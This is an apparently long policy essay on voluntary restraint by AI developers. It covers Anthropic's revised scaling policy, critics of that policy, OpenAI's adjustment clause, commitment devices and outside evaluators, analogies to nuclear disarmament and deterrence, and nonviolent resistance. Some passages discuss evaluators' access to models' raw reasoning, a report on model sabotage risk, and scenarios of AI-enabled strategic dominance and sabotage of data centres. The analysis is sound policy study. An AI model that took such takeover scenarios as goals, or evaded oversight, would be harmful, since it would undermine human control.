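An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists two situations in which the company will still delay development. Both concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the pace of 2018 to 2024.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

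Together, these terms resemble the strategy that makes joint restraint possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the leader slows down and stays slow if the follower slows down too. But they require no delay in the most likely case, in which several rivals are close behind and at least one is careless. The policy also gives no figure for a "significant" lead, and Anthropic decides whether its lead qualifies.

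By November 2026 Anthropic had said that its models met its threshold for dramatically speeding up research. American rivals were at most a few months behind, so it could hardly claim clear evidence that none of them would soon catch up. Its six-week delay therefore seems to have been voluntary rather than required by the policy. Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

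### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace, an argument it repeated in June. It added that a careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research if it fell behind.

In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) added three practical reasons. First, its thresholds for danger had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that it was high either. Longer studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some safeguards were beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND considers the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".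 Anthropic could have defined the later safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

Karnofsky also describes facing the commitment problem from inside Anthropic. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the later capability thresholds, its own policy would force it to slow down, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

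He also believes that a policy like this would not make any frontier company pause alone for long. He argues that some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, and that without clear evidence of danger the public would think the company that paused was raising a false alarm.

### What the critics say

Critics complain that people had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause. Few of them wanted the company to pause just because it had promised to. Thezvi, who collects statements from critics and Anthropic's staff in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company was right to admit that it would not keep its word, but that it should still face the consequences of breaking it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argues that the company used the pledge to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and make the case for voluntary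 commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly agrees. He says the company showed poor judgement in its early statements, which made the commitments sound much firmer than they were. He also says many staff could see early discussion of a policy like version 3.0 in January 2025. If so, Anthropic was considering a much weaker promise for more than a year while the stronger one was still in force.

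Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argues in a discussion there of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. He adds that the policy did not mention the condition that mattered most, which was whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had defended it in 2023, replies that he had said only that the policy made the lines clear, not that Anthropic would never move them.

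Karnofsky answers that he always expected large revisions to the policy and saw it as a way to encourage regulation. Habryka accepts this as a fair account of Karnofsky's own views, but says he heard from other employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, also disliked the change at first. They came to prefer it to pausing and falling behind, or to keeping the pledge and then using the exception. Using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to describe any increase in risk as small. They still worry that the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will weaken theirs without becoming more open in return.

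### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, has a similar exception. The April 2025 version lets the company lower its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

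OpenAI's clause is harder to abuse than Anthropic's old exception in one respect, because it depends on a release, which is public. Anthropic could act on its own forecast that a rival was about to cross a line. But in both cases the company decides whether the conditions hold.

Both companies also rely on marginal risk, the risk that one developer adds to what others already cause. This makes sense for some kinds of misuse, because if a terrorist can already get help from one model without safeguards, a second such model adds little risk. It makes less sense for accidents and loss of control, because each developer adds a hazard of its own. Five equally dangerous developers could each truthfully say that they cause only a fifth of the total risk, and on that reasoning none would stop.

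A clause that requires a developer to keep stronger safeguards than a careless rival sets a low standard. If the rival's safeguards rate 3 out of 10, every other developer with such a clause could drop to 4 and still comply.

### What could make a promise believable

Anthropic's staff and critics both compared the old policy to the ropes that tied Odysseus to the mast, which let him hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The ropes worked because he could not untie them himself. A developer could bind itself in several ways, but most leave it some power to release itself.

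Publishing thresholds puts a company's reputation at stake, which can be enough to make it adopt safeguards that are difficult but practical. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would be easier to jailbreak (trick into giving forbidden help) if the policy had not made jailbreak resistance a public goal. Staff in many departments knew that the leadership wanted it, and nobody wanted to be the reason the company missed it. But embarrassment hurts a company far less than a long pause would, and the company can avoid the embarrassment by rewriting the threshold beforehand.

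Corporate structure can give the decision to people who gain less from continuing. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company and elect some of its directors. Under version 3.0 of the company's policy, the trust and the board must both approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk. But the board only has to consult the trust about changes to the policy itself. Thezvi doubts that the trust would stand up to the company, given the trust's members and record. A structure can also fail when ownership changes. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that Demis Hassabis turned down higher offers for DeepMind so that Google would buy it and set up an ethics board, and that Google then broke its promises about the board.

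Sunk costs, which a company cannot recover, often reveal its intentions more than they constrain it. Anthropic will not get back the six weeks it has given up, but that loss does not stop it from training a model in January. A cost binds a company only if it makes resuming more expensive. For example, a developer could sell its place in the queue for chips, or deposit $10 billion that it would forfeit if it trained a model above an agreed size. The deposit would work only if it exceeded the gain from training and an independent judge decided whether the company had broken the rule. Existing investments make restraint harder to sustain, because companies have to earn back what they have spent on data centres.

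Law is the strongest commitment device, because a company cannot repeal it. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and a developer can change its framework if it publishes its reasons. A developer can also promise less in the legal document than it does elsewhere. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, and thezvi describes this as one submission for the law and a different one "for real".

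Amodei's legislative proposals would go much further. A government agency could block the training or use of a model that lacked adequate safeguards, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Such a law would make each company's promise believable by turning it into a rule that also binds its rivals, so a developer that wants to bind itself has good reason to lobby for one. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, written by an early supporter of such policies, likewise argues that voluntary policies are no substitute for regulation. Until a law passes, a developer acting alone depends on weaker ways to bind itself.

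### What embedded evaluators can see

Embedded evaluators make it more likely that others will find out if a company breaks a promise. Suppose exposure would cost a company $5 billion. If evaluators raise the chance of exposure from 20% to 80%, the expected cost of cheating rises from $1 billion to $4 billion. That would deter a company that stood to gain $3 billion from cheating, but not one that stood to gain $10 billion.

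Outside assessors already had considerable access before Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to treat them much like employees. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that the assessors received unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a larger trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

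Anthropic's policy also provides for outside reviews of its risk reports, but requires one only if a report covers highly capable models and its public version omits important information. Reviewers and their organisations must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers see everything except what the company must remove for legal reasons, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticise the company but not reveal confidential information. In April 2026 Anthropic also let the trust request reviews and approve the reviewers.

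Thezvi thinks that the September pledge was excellent but that the companies have not fully kept it. He writes that they have let evaluators in without giving them the full access an employee has, because they have intellectual property to protect and find the process expensive and annoying.

An evaluator with access to a finished model can test what it does, but may not know that the company has begun to train another. An employee might hear about the new run from colleagues or notice where the computing power was going. To verify a pause, evaluators would need to see records of computing use and talk freely to staff, even if they never saw the research methods that companies most want to protect.

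Even full access would not give evaluators the power to stop a developer. Amodei compares their role to bank supervision, but bank supervisors have legal powers. An evaluator without such powers can only warn the public, the board or the government, and a confidentiality agreement may limit those warnings.

### The charge of self-interest

Some critics see restraint as a business strategy. The conservative website Hot Air argues that Amodei wants rules that hold back his competitors, enforced by auditors who belong to the same movement as Anthropic's founders. It quotes a social media post claiming that Anthropic missed its training schedule by six weeks and presented the delay as a moral choice. Neither claim comes with much evidence. Outsiders cannot easily disprove the second because they have not seen the schedule, but evaluators with access to internal plans could.

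EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (September 2026) describes more ordinary benefits. A slowdown could delay stricter laws, while costly safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. A slowdown would also give companies time to earn back what they have spent, and a convenient explanation if their models stopped improving.

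Restraint is a weaker signal of good intentions when it brings publicity and recruits, because a self-interested developer then has more reason to pause. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or purely self-interested, and that a careful developer would pause with 90% probability and a self-interested one with 10% probability. A pause then raises the observer's belief that the developer is careful from 50% to 90%. If publicity and recruits make a self-interested developer 60% likely to pause, the same pause raises that belief only from 50% to 60%.

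The details of a proposal are better evidence than the fact that a company supports one. Hot Air reproduces a claim that draft legislation from Anthropic defined frontier models as those trained with at least 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of what current frontier models use. A threshold that low would burden many smaller firms, although Amodei says he wants to regulate frontier companies. But two of his other positions don't obviously favor the largest developers. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with regulations.

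If a delay gives researchers six weeks to improve a model's safety, the model is safer whether the company acted from conscience or for publicity. Self-interest can even make restraint more reliable, because a company that profits from holding back has no reason to break its promise. But this is true only while restraint is profitable, and a long pause near a dangerous level of capability probably would not be. A company's motives therefore matter more for predicting whether it will accept a longer delay than for judging one that has already happened.

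### Promises that are too firm

A developer that can bind itself may commit to a rule that turns out to be a mistake. Karnofsky points out that more than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk from its models was high, even after helping to fund a randomised trial. If it had promised to stop at that threshold, it might have given up its lead because of a danger that nobody could confirm. He also suspects that the emphasis on protecting model weights in Anthropic's policy drew attention away from many smaller security improvements. Staff who think a rule is unreasonable may also follow its wording without trying to serve its purpose.

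These are good reasons to choose promises carefully, but they don't show that a company should be able to drop one whenever it likes. A company can safely make some promises firm because it can keep them whatever its rivals do. Williams and Freund suggest setting minimum staffing or spending for safety goals and requiring board approval to release models above a certain capability.

A developer could make its promises to pause slow to revise instead of impossible to revise. Anthropic can weaken a promise without advance notice, because it has to publish a new version of its policy only by the day it takes effect. It could instead make stricter rules take effect at once and looser ones after six months. If rivals were three months behind, Anthropic could not weaken its promise in time to protect its lead, but it could still correct a mistake within six months. However, it could abolish the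 waiting period as easily as any other rule unless the trust or a court had the power to stop it.

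## Deterrence: whether restraint invites exploitation

A country that gives up a weapon risks much more than a company that risks its lead by holding back, because an armed rival may then attack the country or make demands it cannot refuse. Deterrence prevents an act by threatening a response that makes the act not worth doing, so a country without the means to respond cannot make the threat. Philosophers debated this danger in the 1970s and 1980s, asking whether the United States should give up its nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own.

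### The debate on unilateral nuclear disarmament

The worry about disarming starts with a country whose only reliable guard against attack or blackmail is its threat to retaliate, a situation described in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978). Carrying out the threat would kill millions of innocent people after the threat had failed to protect anyone. Kavka argued that it could still be right to intend to retaliate, because the intention might prevent the attack.

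In a 1982 article, "Missiles and Morals", the philosopher Douglas Lackey argued for disarming by comparing the likely deaths, and he summarised the argument in *Immoral Risks* (1985). He claimed that a two-sided nuclear war, the most likely kind if the United States kept its weapons, would kill at least 15 times as many people as a one-sided attack, the most likely kind if it disarmed. Deterrence would therefore save lives only if it made war less than one-fifteenth as likely as an attack after disarmament, and Lackey did not believe that it did.

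The figures below are based on illustrative assumptions: a one-sided attack would kill 10 million people, a two-sided war would kill 150 million, and a country that keeps its weapons has a 2% chance of such a war over 30 years. The expected number of deaths is the chance of each event multiplied by its death toll.

| Chance of attack after disarming | Expected deaths if the country keeps its weapons | Expected deaths if it disarms |
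|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 million | 0.5 million |
| 20% | 3 million | 2 million |
| 30% | 3 million | 3 million |
| 50% | 3 million | 5 million |

Disarming is better as long as the chance of attack stays below 30%. But if deterrence is more reliable, with only a 0.2% chance of war, that threshold falls to 3%. People who agree on how terrible each kind of war would be can therefore disagree about whether to disarm.

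Blackmail makes the comparison harder, because a country may give in without anyone dying. Suppose domination by the blackmailer would be as bad as 20 million deaths and the chance of attack after disarming is 5%. Disarming is then better only if the chance of successful blackmail is below 12.5%. Lackey's 15-to-1 comparison counts only deaths, though he writes that his 1982 article also considered blackmail.

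Kavka and Russell Hardin published criticisms of Lackey's article, and Lackey replied in the same issue of the journal with *Disarmament Revisited* (1983). Hardin compared unilateral disarmament with mutual disarmament. If both sides disarm, neither can attack the other, so a treaty that both sides kept would be better than either of Lackey's options. But a country whose opponent refuses to sign still has to choose between those two options.

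McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, quotes and criticises Kavka's rule for people who can say which of two disasters is worse and which is more likely, but cannot put reliable numbers on either. Kavka held that they should choose the policy with the lowest chance of any disaster, even if the disaster it risks is the worse one. He thought nuclear war under deterrence was less likely than Soviet domination after disarmament, so he favoured keeping the weapons. In the table's second row, following his rule would mean choosing deterrence, with a 2% chance of war, over disarmament, with a 20% chance of attack, although disarmament has fewer expected deaths.

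Jefferson McMahan replied that each policy risks both disasters, since deterrence might fail to prevent domination and a nuclear war could still follow disarmament. Suppose keeping the weapons carries a 5% chance of war and a 4% chance of domination, while disarming carries an 8% chance of domination and almost no chance of a large war. War under deterrence is then less likely than domination after disarmament, as Kavka assumed, but disarming has the lower total risk, about 8% against 9%. Without reliable numbers, nobody can tell whether Kavka's rule favours deterrence.

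By 1985 Lackey had added the objection that deterrence put people at risk who could not impose any similar risk in return. The five countries that practised it had about a third of the world's population, and the other two thirds bore the risk of fallout and a nuclear winter. This objection does not depend on which policy causes fewer deaths.

### What would tempt an attacker

Whether disarming makes an attack more likely depends largely on why the opponent might attack. Disarming removes the motive of a government that would attack because it fears the other side is about to, but it also removes the obstacle for a government that wants something the other side's weapons prevent it from taking.

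Suppose the chance of attack is 0.5% a year, of which 0.4 percentage points come from fear and 0.1 from ambition. If disarming removes the fear but triples the part from ambition, the chance of attack falls to 0.3%. If ambition instead accounts for 0.4 points and fear for 0.1, disarming raises the chance to 1.2%.

McMahan thought fear and error caused most of the danger. Each side was building weapons accurate enough to destroy the other's missiles, which gave both a reason to strike first in a crisis, and false alarms were common. Without nuclear weapons, America could not launch a first strike or respond to a false alarm, and Soviet missiles aimed at American silos would have no targets. He also thought the Soviet Union might respond with large cuts of its own.

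He conceded that disarming might significantly increase the risk of blackmail, but he gave three reasons why a Soviet government might hold back:

- An attempt at blackmail would probably make the United States rearm.
- It would frighten other countries into building nuclear weapons of their own.
- Even if it succeeded, the Soviet Union would have to control a large and hostile population on another continent.

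Rearming takes time, however, and a blackmailer could threaten to attack as soon as rearmament began. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* puts more weight on ambition and warns that unilateral steps could embolden aggressors if nobody reciprocates. Neither side could measure how much disarming would raise the risk, because no country had given up a large nuclear arsenal while a rival kept one.

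### Cutting back without disarming

A country can reduce its arsenal and still be able to retaliate. Horowitz treats unilateralism as a matter of degree, with total disarmament as only one form. McMahan claims only that disarming would be better than deterrence as the United States then practised it. He allows that minimal deterrence might be better than both. Under that policy, a country keeps the smallest arsenal that will deter a nuclear attack and does not try to deter anything else.

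Large cuts can be safe even if they leave a country with fewer warheads than its opponent. If a country has 1,000 warheads and 40% of them would survive a surprise attack, it can retaliate with 400. If 100 would be enough to make any attack a disaster for the attacker, the country can cut its arsenal to 250, as long as the same proportion would survive.

Carl Shulman, who objects to early unilateral pauses, uses this distinction to compare nuclear weapons with AI. He supports international agreements to reduce nuclear arsenals, but he opposes NATO immediately destroying all its nuclear weapons, because Russia and China could then extort concessions from its members, and the remaining nuclear states could still go to war with each other. He thinks unilateral cuts can be a very good gesture if they leave a deterrent, which need not be large. In his view, a country would sacrifice much more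 by giving up its lead in AI.

The comparison with nuclear weapons depends on whether AI has anything like a minimal arsenal. A hundred surviving warheads deter an opponent with 5,000 almost as well as they deter one with 500. Nobody knows whether an AI model two years behind the frontier would still protect its owner against the best model. A country could safely stop at some level of capability only if protection doesn't depend on keeping up with the frontier.

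A country can deter an attack by threatening to punish the attacker or by making sure the attack would fail. McMahan calls the second method deterrence by gain denial, and it may suit AI better. Secure software, protected power grids and stocks of vaccines would reduce what an enemy could gain from better AI, and a country could build up all of these defenses during a pause in training.

### What a frontier model could deter

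A frontier model is not obviously a deterrent. For it to be one, its owner would have to be able to use it to threaten a particular opponent with something that opponent fears, such as a cyberattack on its power grid. The opponent would have to know about the threat, and the owner would have to be able to carry it out even after the opponent struck first. A chatbot on sale to the public does not threaten anyone in this way, and the companies that build frontier models do not retaliate against foreign governments.

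A company that falls behind suffers mostly commercial losses, and its rivals cannot use their better models to force it to surrender. It may be more exposed to hackers who use those models, though it can usually buy the same models for its own defence. It may also go bankrupt, but that is not the kind of coercion that worried Kavka.

A state has more to fear, because another state could use advanced AI to threaten its population or army. But if one American company paused, others close behind it could continue, and the US government could turn to them. The United States would also keep its nuclear weapons and existing models.

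An opponent could dominate the United States only if its AI could defeat American nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could destroy a rival's infrastructure or overpower its conventional forces, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent nuclear retaliation, for example by using AI to find every nuclear submarine and mobile launcher, or by building an effective missile defence.

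It is far from certain that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that an attacker would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require several difficult technical advances at once. If the attacker missed one submarine, it might lose several cities. Still, a government that was behind in AI might not want to rely on its rival's caution.

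### The authoritarian rival

The strongest argument that restraint invites exploitation is that an authoritarian state might build the decisive AI system first and use it to make its rule permanent. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with a strategic monopoly could reshape the world as it wished, and that AI surveillance might support an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

Such a regime could be much worse than the Soviet domination that McMahan discussed. He thought the Soviet Union would face insurmountable problems in controlling the American population. A government that could use AI to watch everyone, and to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse orders, might not have those problems. McMahan also relied on the possibility of rearmament, but a permanently dominant state could prevent its rivals from catching up. If the loss would last for centuries, even a small increase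 in its probability matters.

The argument that restraint invites exploitation is much stronger against a long national pause than against a pause by one company. Amodei estimates that a year-long national pause could use up the whole American lead over China. If only one American company paused, a Chinese developer would still have to overtake the other American companies.

We can weigh extinction against permanent dictatorship in the same way as war against domination. If permanent dictatorship is half as bad as human extinction, a pause that lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of dictatorship by less than two. If dictatorship is just as bad as extinction, the limit is one point. McMahan defends a similar principle for nuclear weapons, though he thinks extinction is much worse because it would prevent future generations from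 existing.

The argument also assumes that whoever builds the decisive system can control it. If nobody can, an authoritarian victory will not lead to lasting rule by anyone. The authoritarian threat is therefore most serious if alignment is fairly easy, which is also when racing is least likely to cause an accident. The more difficult someone thinks alignment is, the more reason they have to fear the race rather than a rival's success.

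Racing can also help the authoritarian state, which may steal or copy what the leader builds. Even if a democracy wins, some danger remains, because its government might use a strategic monopoly against its own citizens.

### When racing provokes an attack

A country that races may be in more danger than one that holds back, if its rivals would rather attack than let it win. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, it threatens them whether it succeeds or loses control of the system. The other states can therefore threaten to sabotage the project, through anything from covert cyberattacks on training runs to physical attacks on data centres.

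Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they propose that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what is happening inside those centres. They have little faith in voluntary pauses by the industry because, they say, governments would still see AI as a route to military dominance.

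MAIM would nevertheless make a national pause safer. A country that had stopped training frontier models could still attack a rival's data centres with existing cyberweapons or missiles, so its deterrent would not depend on keeping up in AI. That would be the nearest equivalent to a minimal nuclear arsenal. A company has no such option, because it cannot lawfully sabotage its competitors.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, has objected that MAIM's red lines are unclear and that its threats may not be credible. A red line is the point a state must not cross if it wants to avoid a response. A nuclear attack is an obvious red line, but AI improves gradually and mostly out of sight. It is unclear whether a state would cross the line by starting a large training run, by using AI to automate its research, or only by building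 a weapon.

Timing makes it harder to choose a red line. If a state needs four months to discover a dangerous project, decide what to do and sabotage it, but its rival needs only three months to get from the red line to a decisive system, the sabotage would come too late. An earlier line would leave more time, but it might also cover ordinary commercial work, and few people would believe a threat to bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over every large training run.

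Sabotage must also delay the project long enough to be worth the risk of war. If the rival can restore its model from a backup within weeks, the attacker gains little. And a state that expects sabotage may hide its data centres or bury them, which makes both sides more suspicious and any pause harder to verify.

### How a leading state could reassure its rivals

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could reduce the danger of such an attack if it were ahead. By restraint, they mean showing that the United States would not engage in "trampling", their term for using powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries. This is narrower than holding back from development, because the United States might still build powerful AI. They argue that this restraint would benefit the United States even if it could win a war against a strong rival, because the war would be extremely destructive.

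In the hardest case, the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to use it. Patell and Guest doubt that their measures could fully reassure such a rival. In practice, a rival would be unsure whether AI can give any state such an advantage, whether the United States is about to gain it, and whether the United States would use it to trample others.

Suppose the rival puts these chances at 50%, 60% and 50%, each given the ones before it. It then sees a 15% chance of being trampled. Suppose also that attacking would certainly stop the American project but carry a 10% chance of an equally bad nuclear war. The rival then has reason to attack. If the United States can lower the last of the three chances from 50% to 30%, the danger of being trampled falls to 9%, and the rival has reason to wait even though it is not completely convinced.

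Patell and Guest describe two main ways for the United States to do this. It could send costly signals, such as promises that would be damaging to break, or it could give foreclosure guarantees, which are actions that make trampling very difficult or impossible. The measures they list include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into AI model specifications and changing who can authorise the government to use the models.

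Costly signals face two problems that are worse for AI than for most weapons. Patell and Guest call one the power shift problem: a country's promise has to hold even after that country has become much more powerful. Suppose the United States deposited $1 trillion that it would lose if it attacked. The potential loss might deter an attack now, but the sum could look trivial if AI had made the US economy many times larger. An aggressive government could pay for a convincing signal, wait until it had the advantage and then break its word.

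The type shift problem is that a country's intentions can change. Even if a rival trusts the current president, it may not trust the next one, and the prospect of overwhelming power may corrupt leaders who made sincere promises. Making those promises public may not help much. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if the country gained from it, and other countries might no longer be able to.

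However, a rival that expects to catch up within five years might need the promise to last only until then. Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is feasible under realistic uncertainty, but that in the hardest case it would need both a great deal of policy work and technical breakthroughs.

Holding back from development would reassure a rival more directly, because a country cannot misuse a system it has not built. In the example above, a national pause that lowered the chance of an imminent American advantage from 60% to 35% would reduce the danger of trampling to just under 9%, even if the United States made no promise about how it would use its power. The reassurance would last only as long as the pause, and an ambitious rival could use that time to get ahead.

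One company's pause would reassure a foreign government much less, since the US government could still use other companies' models. But it might have some effect. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company's lab, as an extension of American state power. A government that thinks this way may see a leading company's pause as a sign of what US officials intend, even if they had no part in it.

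## Nonviolent resistance: refusal as a source of pressure

Nonviolent resistance is the standard counterexample to the idea that whoever gives up force first must lose, which underlies the fear that restraint invites exploitation. Unarmed movements have brought down governments that had armies, police and prisons, largely through noncooperation, which means withdrawing the labour, obedience, custom or consent that another's project depends on. Some people who want AI developers to stop hope that refusal can work the same way.

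### Gandhi, Gregg and Sharp

Mohandas Gandhi, who led the movement against British rule in India, called his method satyagraha, roughly "holding firmly to truth". In *Hind Swaraj* (1909) he described it as a way of securing rights through one's own suffering instead of by making others suffer. Its practitioners broke unjust laws and accepted the penalty, which Gandhi thought proved their sincerity and might reach an opponent's conscience where argument had failed. He also claimed that Indians had given India to the British by cooperating with them, rather than losing it to the sword, and could take it back by refusing to cooperate.

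In May 1930, rows of Gandhi's followers walked up to the police guarding the Dharasana salt works and did not raise their arms when the police beat them with steel-tipped clubs. Webb Miller, an American reporter, counted 320 injured people in a makeshift hospital, and newspapers in many countries printed his account. The police kept the salt works, but the British government negotiated with Gandhi the next year. India became independent only in 1947, after a world war that exhausted Britain, so nonviolence was not the only cause.

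In *The Power of Nonviolence* (1934), Gregg drew on Gandhi's campaigns to explain why such scenes have an effect. An attacker expects the victim to hit back or run away, and knows how to deal with either. When the victim does neither, the attacker loses confidence and onlookers begin to take the victim's side. Gregg called this "moral jiu-jitsu", comparing the victim to a fighter who gives way so that the opponent falls forward.

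Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, put less weight on conscience. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, argues that rulers have no power of their own. They get it from other people's belief in their authority, labour, skills, habits of obedience and material resources, and from the police and soldiers who punish the disobedient. If enough people stop supplying these things, the ruler becomes an ordinary person. Sharp lists four ways in which a campaign can succeed:

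- Conversion: the opponent comes to agree with the campaign, which rarely happens.
- Accommodation: the opponent still disagrees but grants some of the demands, because that now seems the best option. This appears to be the most common.
- Nonviolent coercion: the opponent wants to continue but no longer can.
- Disintegration: the opponent falls apart, so that nobody is left to surrender.

Sharp also sets demanding conditions. Refusal must be widespread and continue under punishment. People need to act through organisations, because a ruler can deal with isolated individuals one by one. Refusal by administrators and technicians has a disproportionate effect because they are hard to replace.

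Brian Martin, in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989), stresses that people must withdraw consent actively, because grumbling and private alienation do not threaten a ruler. He also criticises Sharp for dividing the world into rulers and subjects, which suits a dictatorship better than a system such as capitalism. The criticism also applies to AI development, because no ruler is in charge of a race between companies. If everyone stopped obeying one chief executive, the other companies would carry on.

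### Defence without weapons

Sharp thought a country could use the same methods instead of military deterrence, a policy he called civilian-based defence. The government trains its population to make the country ungovernable for an invader. If one arrives, officials ignore its orders, workers strike and broadcasters keep transmitting. An invader that expects this has less to gain from invading, so the policy is a form of deterrence by gain denial.

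Parts of the idea have worked. In 1942 most of Norway's teachers refused to join a Nazi-controlled organisation. The occupation government arrested about 1,000 of them and sent several hundred to forced labour in the Arctic, but then gave up its plan. In Czechoslovakia in 1968, officials, broadcasters and crowds could not stop the Soviet Union from removing the reformist leader, Alexander Dubček, but they obstructed the invasion so effectively that his removal took about eight months.

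In both cases the invader wanted to govern the population and needed its cooperation. Civilian-based defence gives no protection against an attacker who only wants to destroy a country, or who can run it without its people.

### How often nonviolent campaigns succeed

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all aimed to bring down a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence for a region. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result. Chenoweth updated the figures in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020).

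| | Nonviolent | Violent |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that succeeded, 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| Successful campaigns in which security forces defected | 52% | 32% |
| Campaigns that succeeded after 2010 | Under 34% | About 8% |

Stephan and Chenoweth give two reasons for the difference. More people are willing to join a nonviolent campaign, and violence against unarmed people is more likely to backfire on the government. Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book of the same title adds that people face fewer moral and physical obstacles to joining a nonviolent campaign.

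The evidence that repression backfires is mixed. When governments used violence, nonviolent campaigns were more than six times as likely to succeed as violent ones. But when Stephan and Chenoweth analysed each kind of campaign separately, government violence made no measurable difference to the outcome. Nonviolent methods also had no significant effect on whether security forces defected.

Stephan and Chenoweth call selection the study's main limitation. Movements that governments crush early are rarely recorded, so the data probably overstate success. If historians had missed 50 failures for every 100 nonviolent campaigns they recorded, the true success rate would be 35% instead of 53%. They would have had to miss slightly more than 100 for the rate to fall to 26%, the rate for violent campaigns. The lists of nonviolent and violent campaigns also come from different sources. Experts on nonviolence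 helped compile the first, while the second draws mainly on a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

The labels "violent" and "nonviolent" are also open to dispute, because many movements use both methods. Stephan and Chenoweth counted a campaign as violent only if it committed a significant amount of violence. *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), by Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley, found that riots were associated with political liberalisation in 103 non-democracies between 1990 and 2004. Some of the successes credited to nonviolence may therefore have come from movements whose supporters also used some violence.

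Chenoweth suggests several causes for the decline since 2010. Governments have learned to divide and discredit movements, and recent campaigns are smaller. They also rely more on demonstrations and less on strikes, so they show opposition without withdrawing much that the government needs.

### Does the rival depend on whoever refuses?

These lessons apply to AI only if the developers being pressured depend on the one that refuses. British officials could not run India without Indian clerks, soldiers and taxpayers, but an AI developer does not need a competitor's cooperation. A company that stops development would therefore put little pressure on its rivals, which could continue without it and may gain its customers.

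However, a frontier developer depends on many other people. The table shows who can withhold what it needs, and how little of that a single rival company controls.

| What a developer needs | Who can withhold it | What one abstaining company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | Its staff and possible recruits | Keep its own staff from moving to the developer |
| Customers | Businesses and the public | Almost nothing, and its own customers may switch |
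| Chips and electricity | Chip makers, cloud and power companies | Hold on to the chips it already has |
| Money | Investors and lenders | Almost nothing |
| New methods | Anyone who would otherwise publish them | Keep its own research private |
| Legal permission and public consent | Voters, courts and governments | Say publicly that nobody can do the work safely |

The last row may matter most. Sharp puts authority first among the sources of power, and a leading developer lends authority to the whole industry by taking part. Politicians can tell themselves that the experts think the work is safe enough to continue. If a leading developer stops and says the work is not safe enough, politicians can no longer tell themselves this as easily. But a rival can continue until a government acts, so the developer that stops still needs other people to respond.

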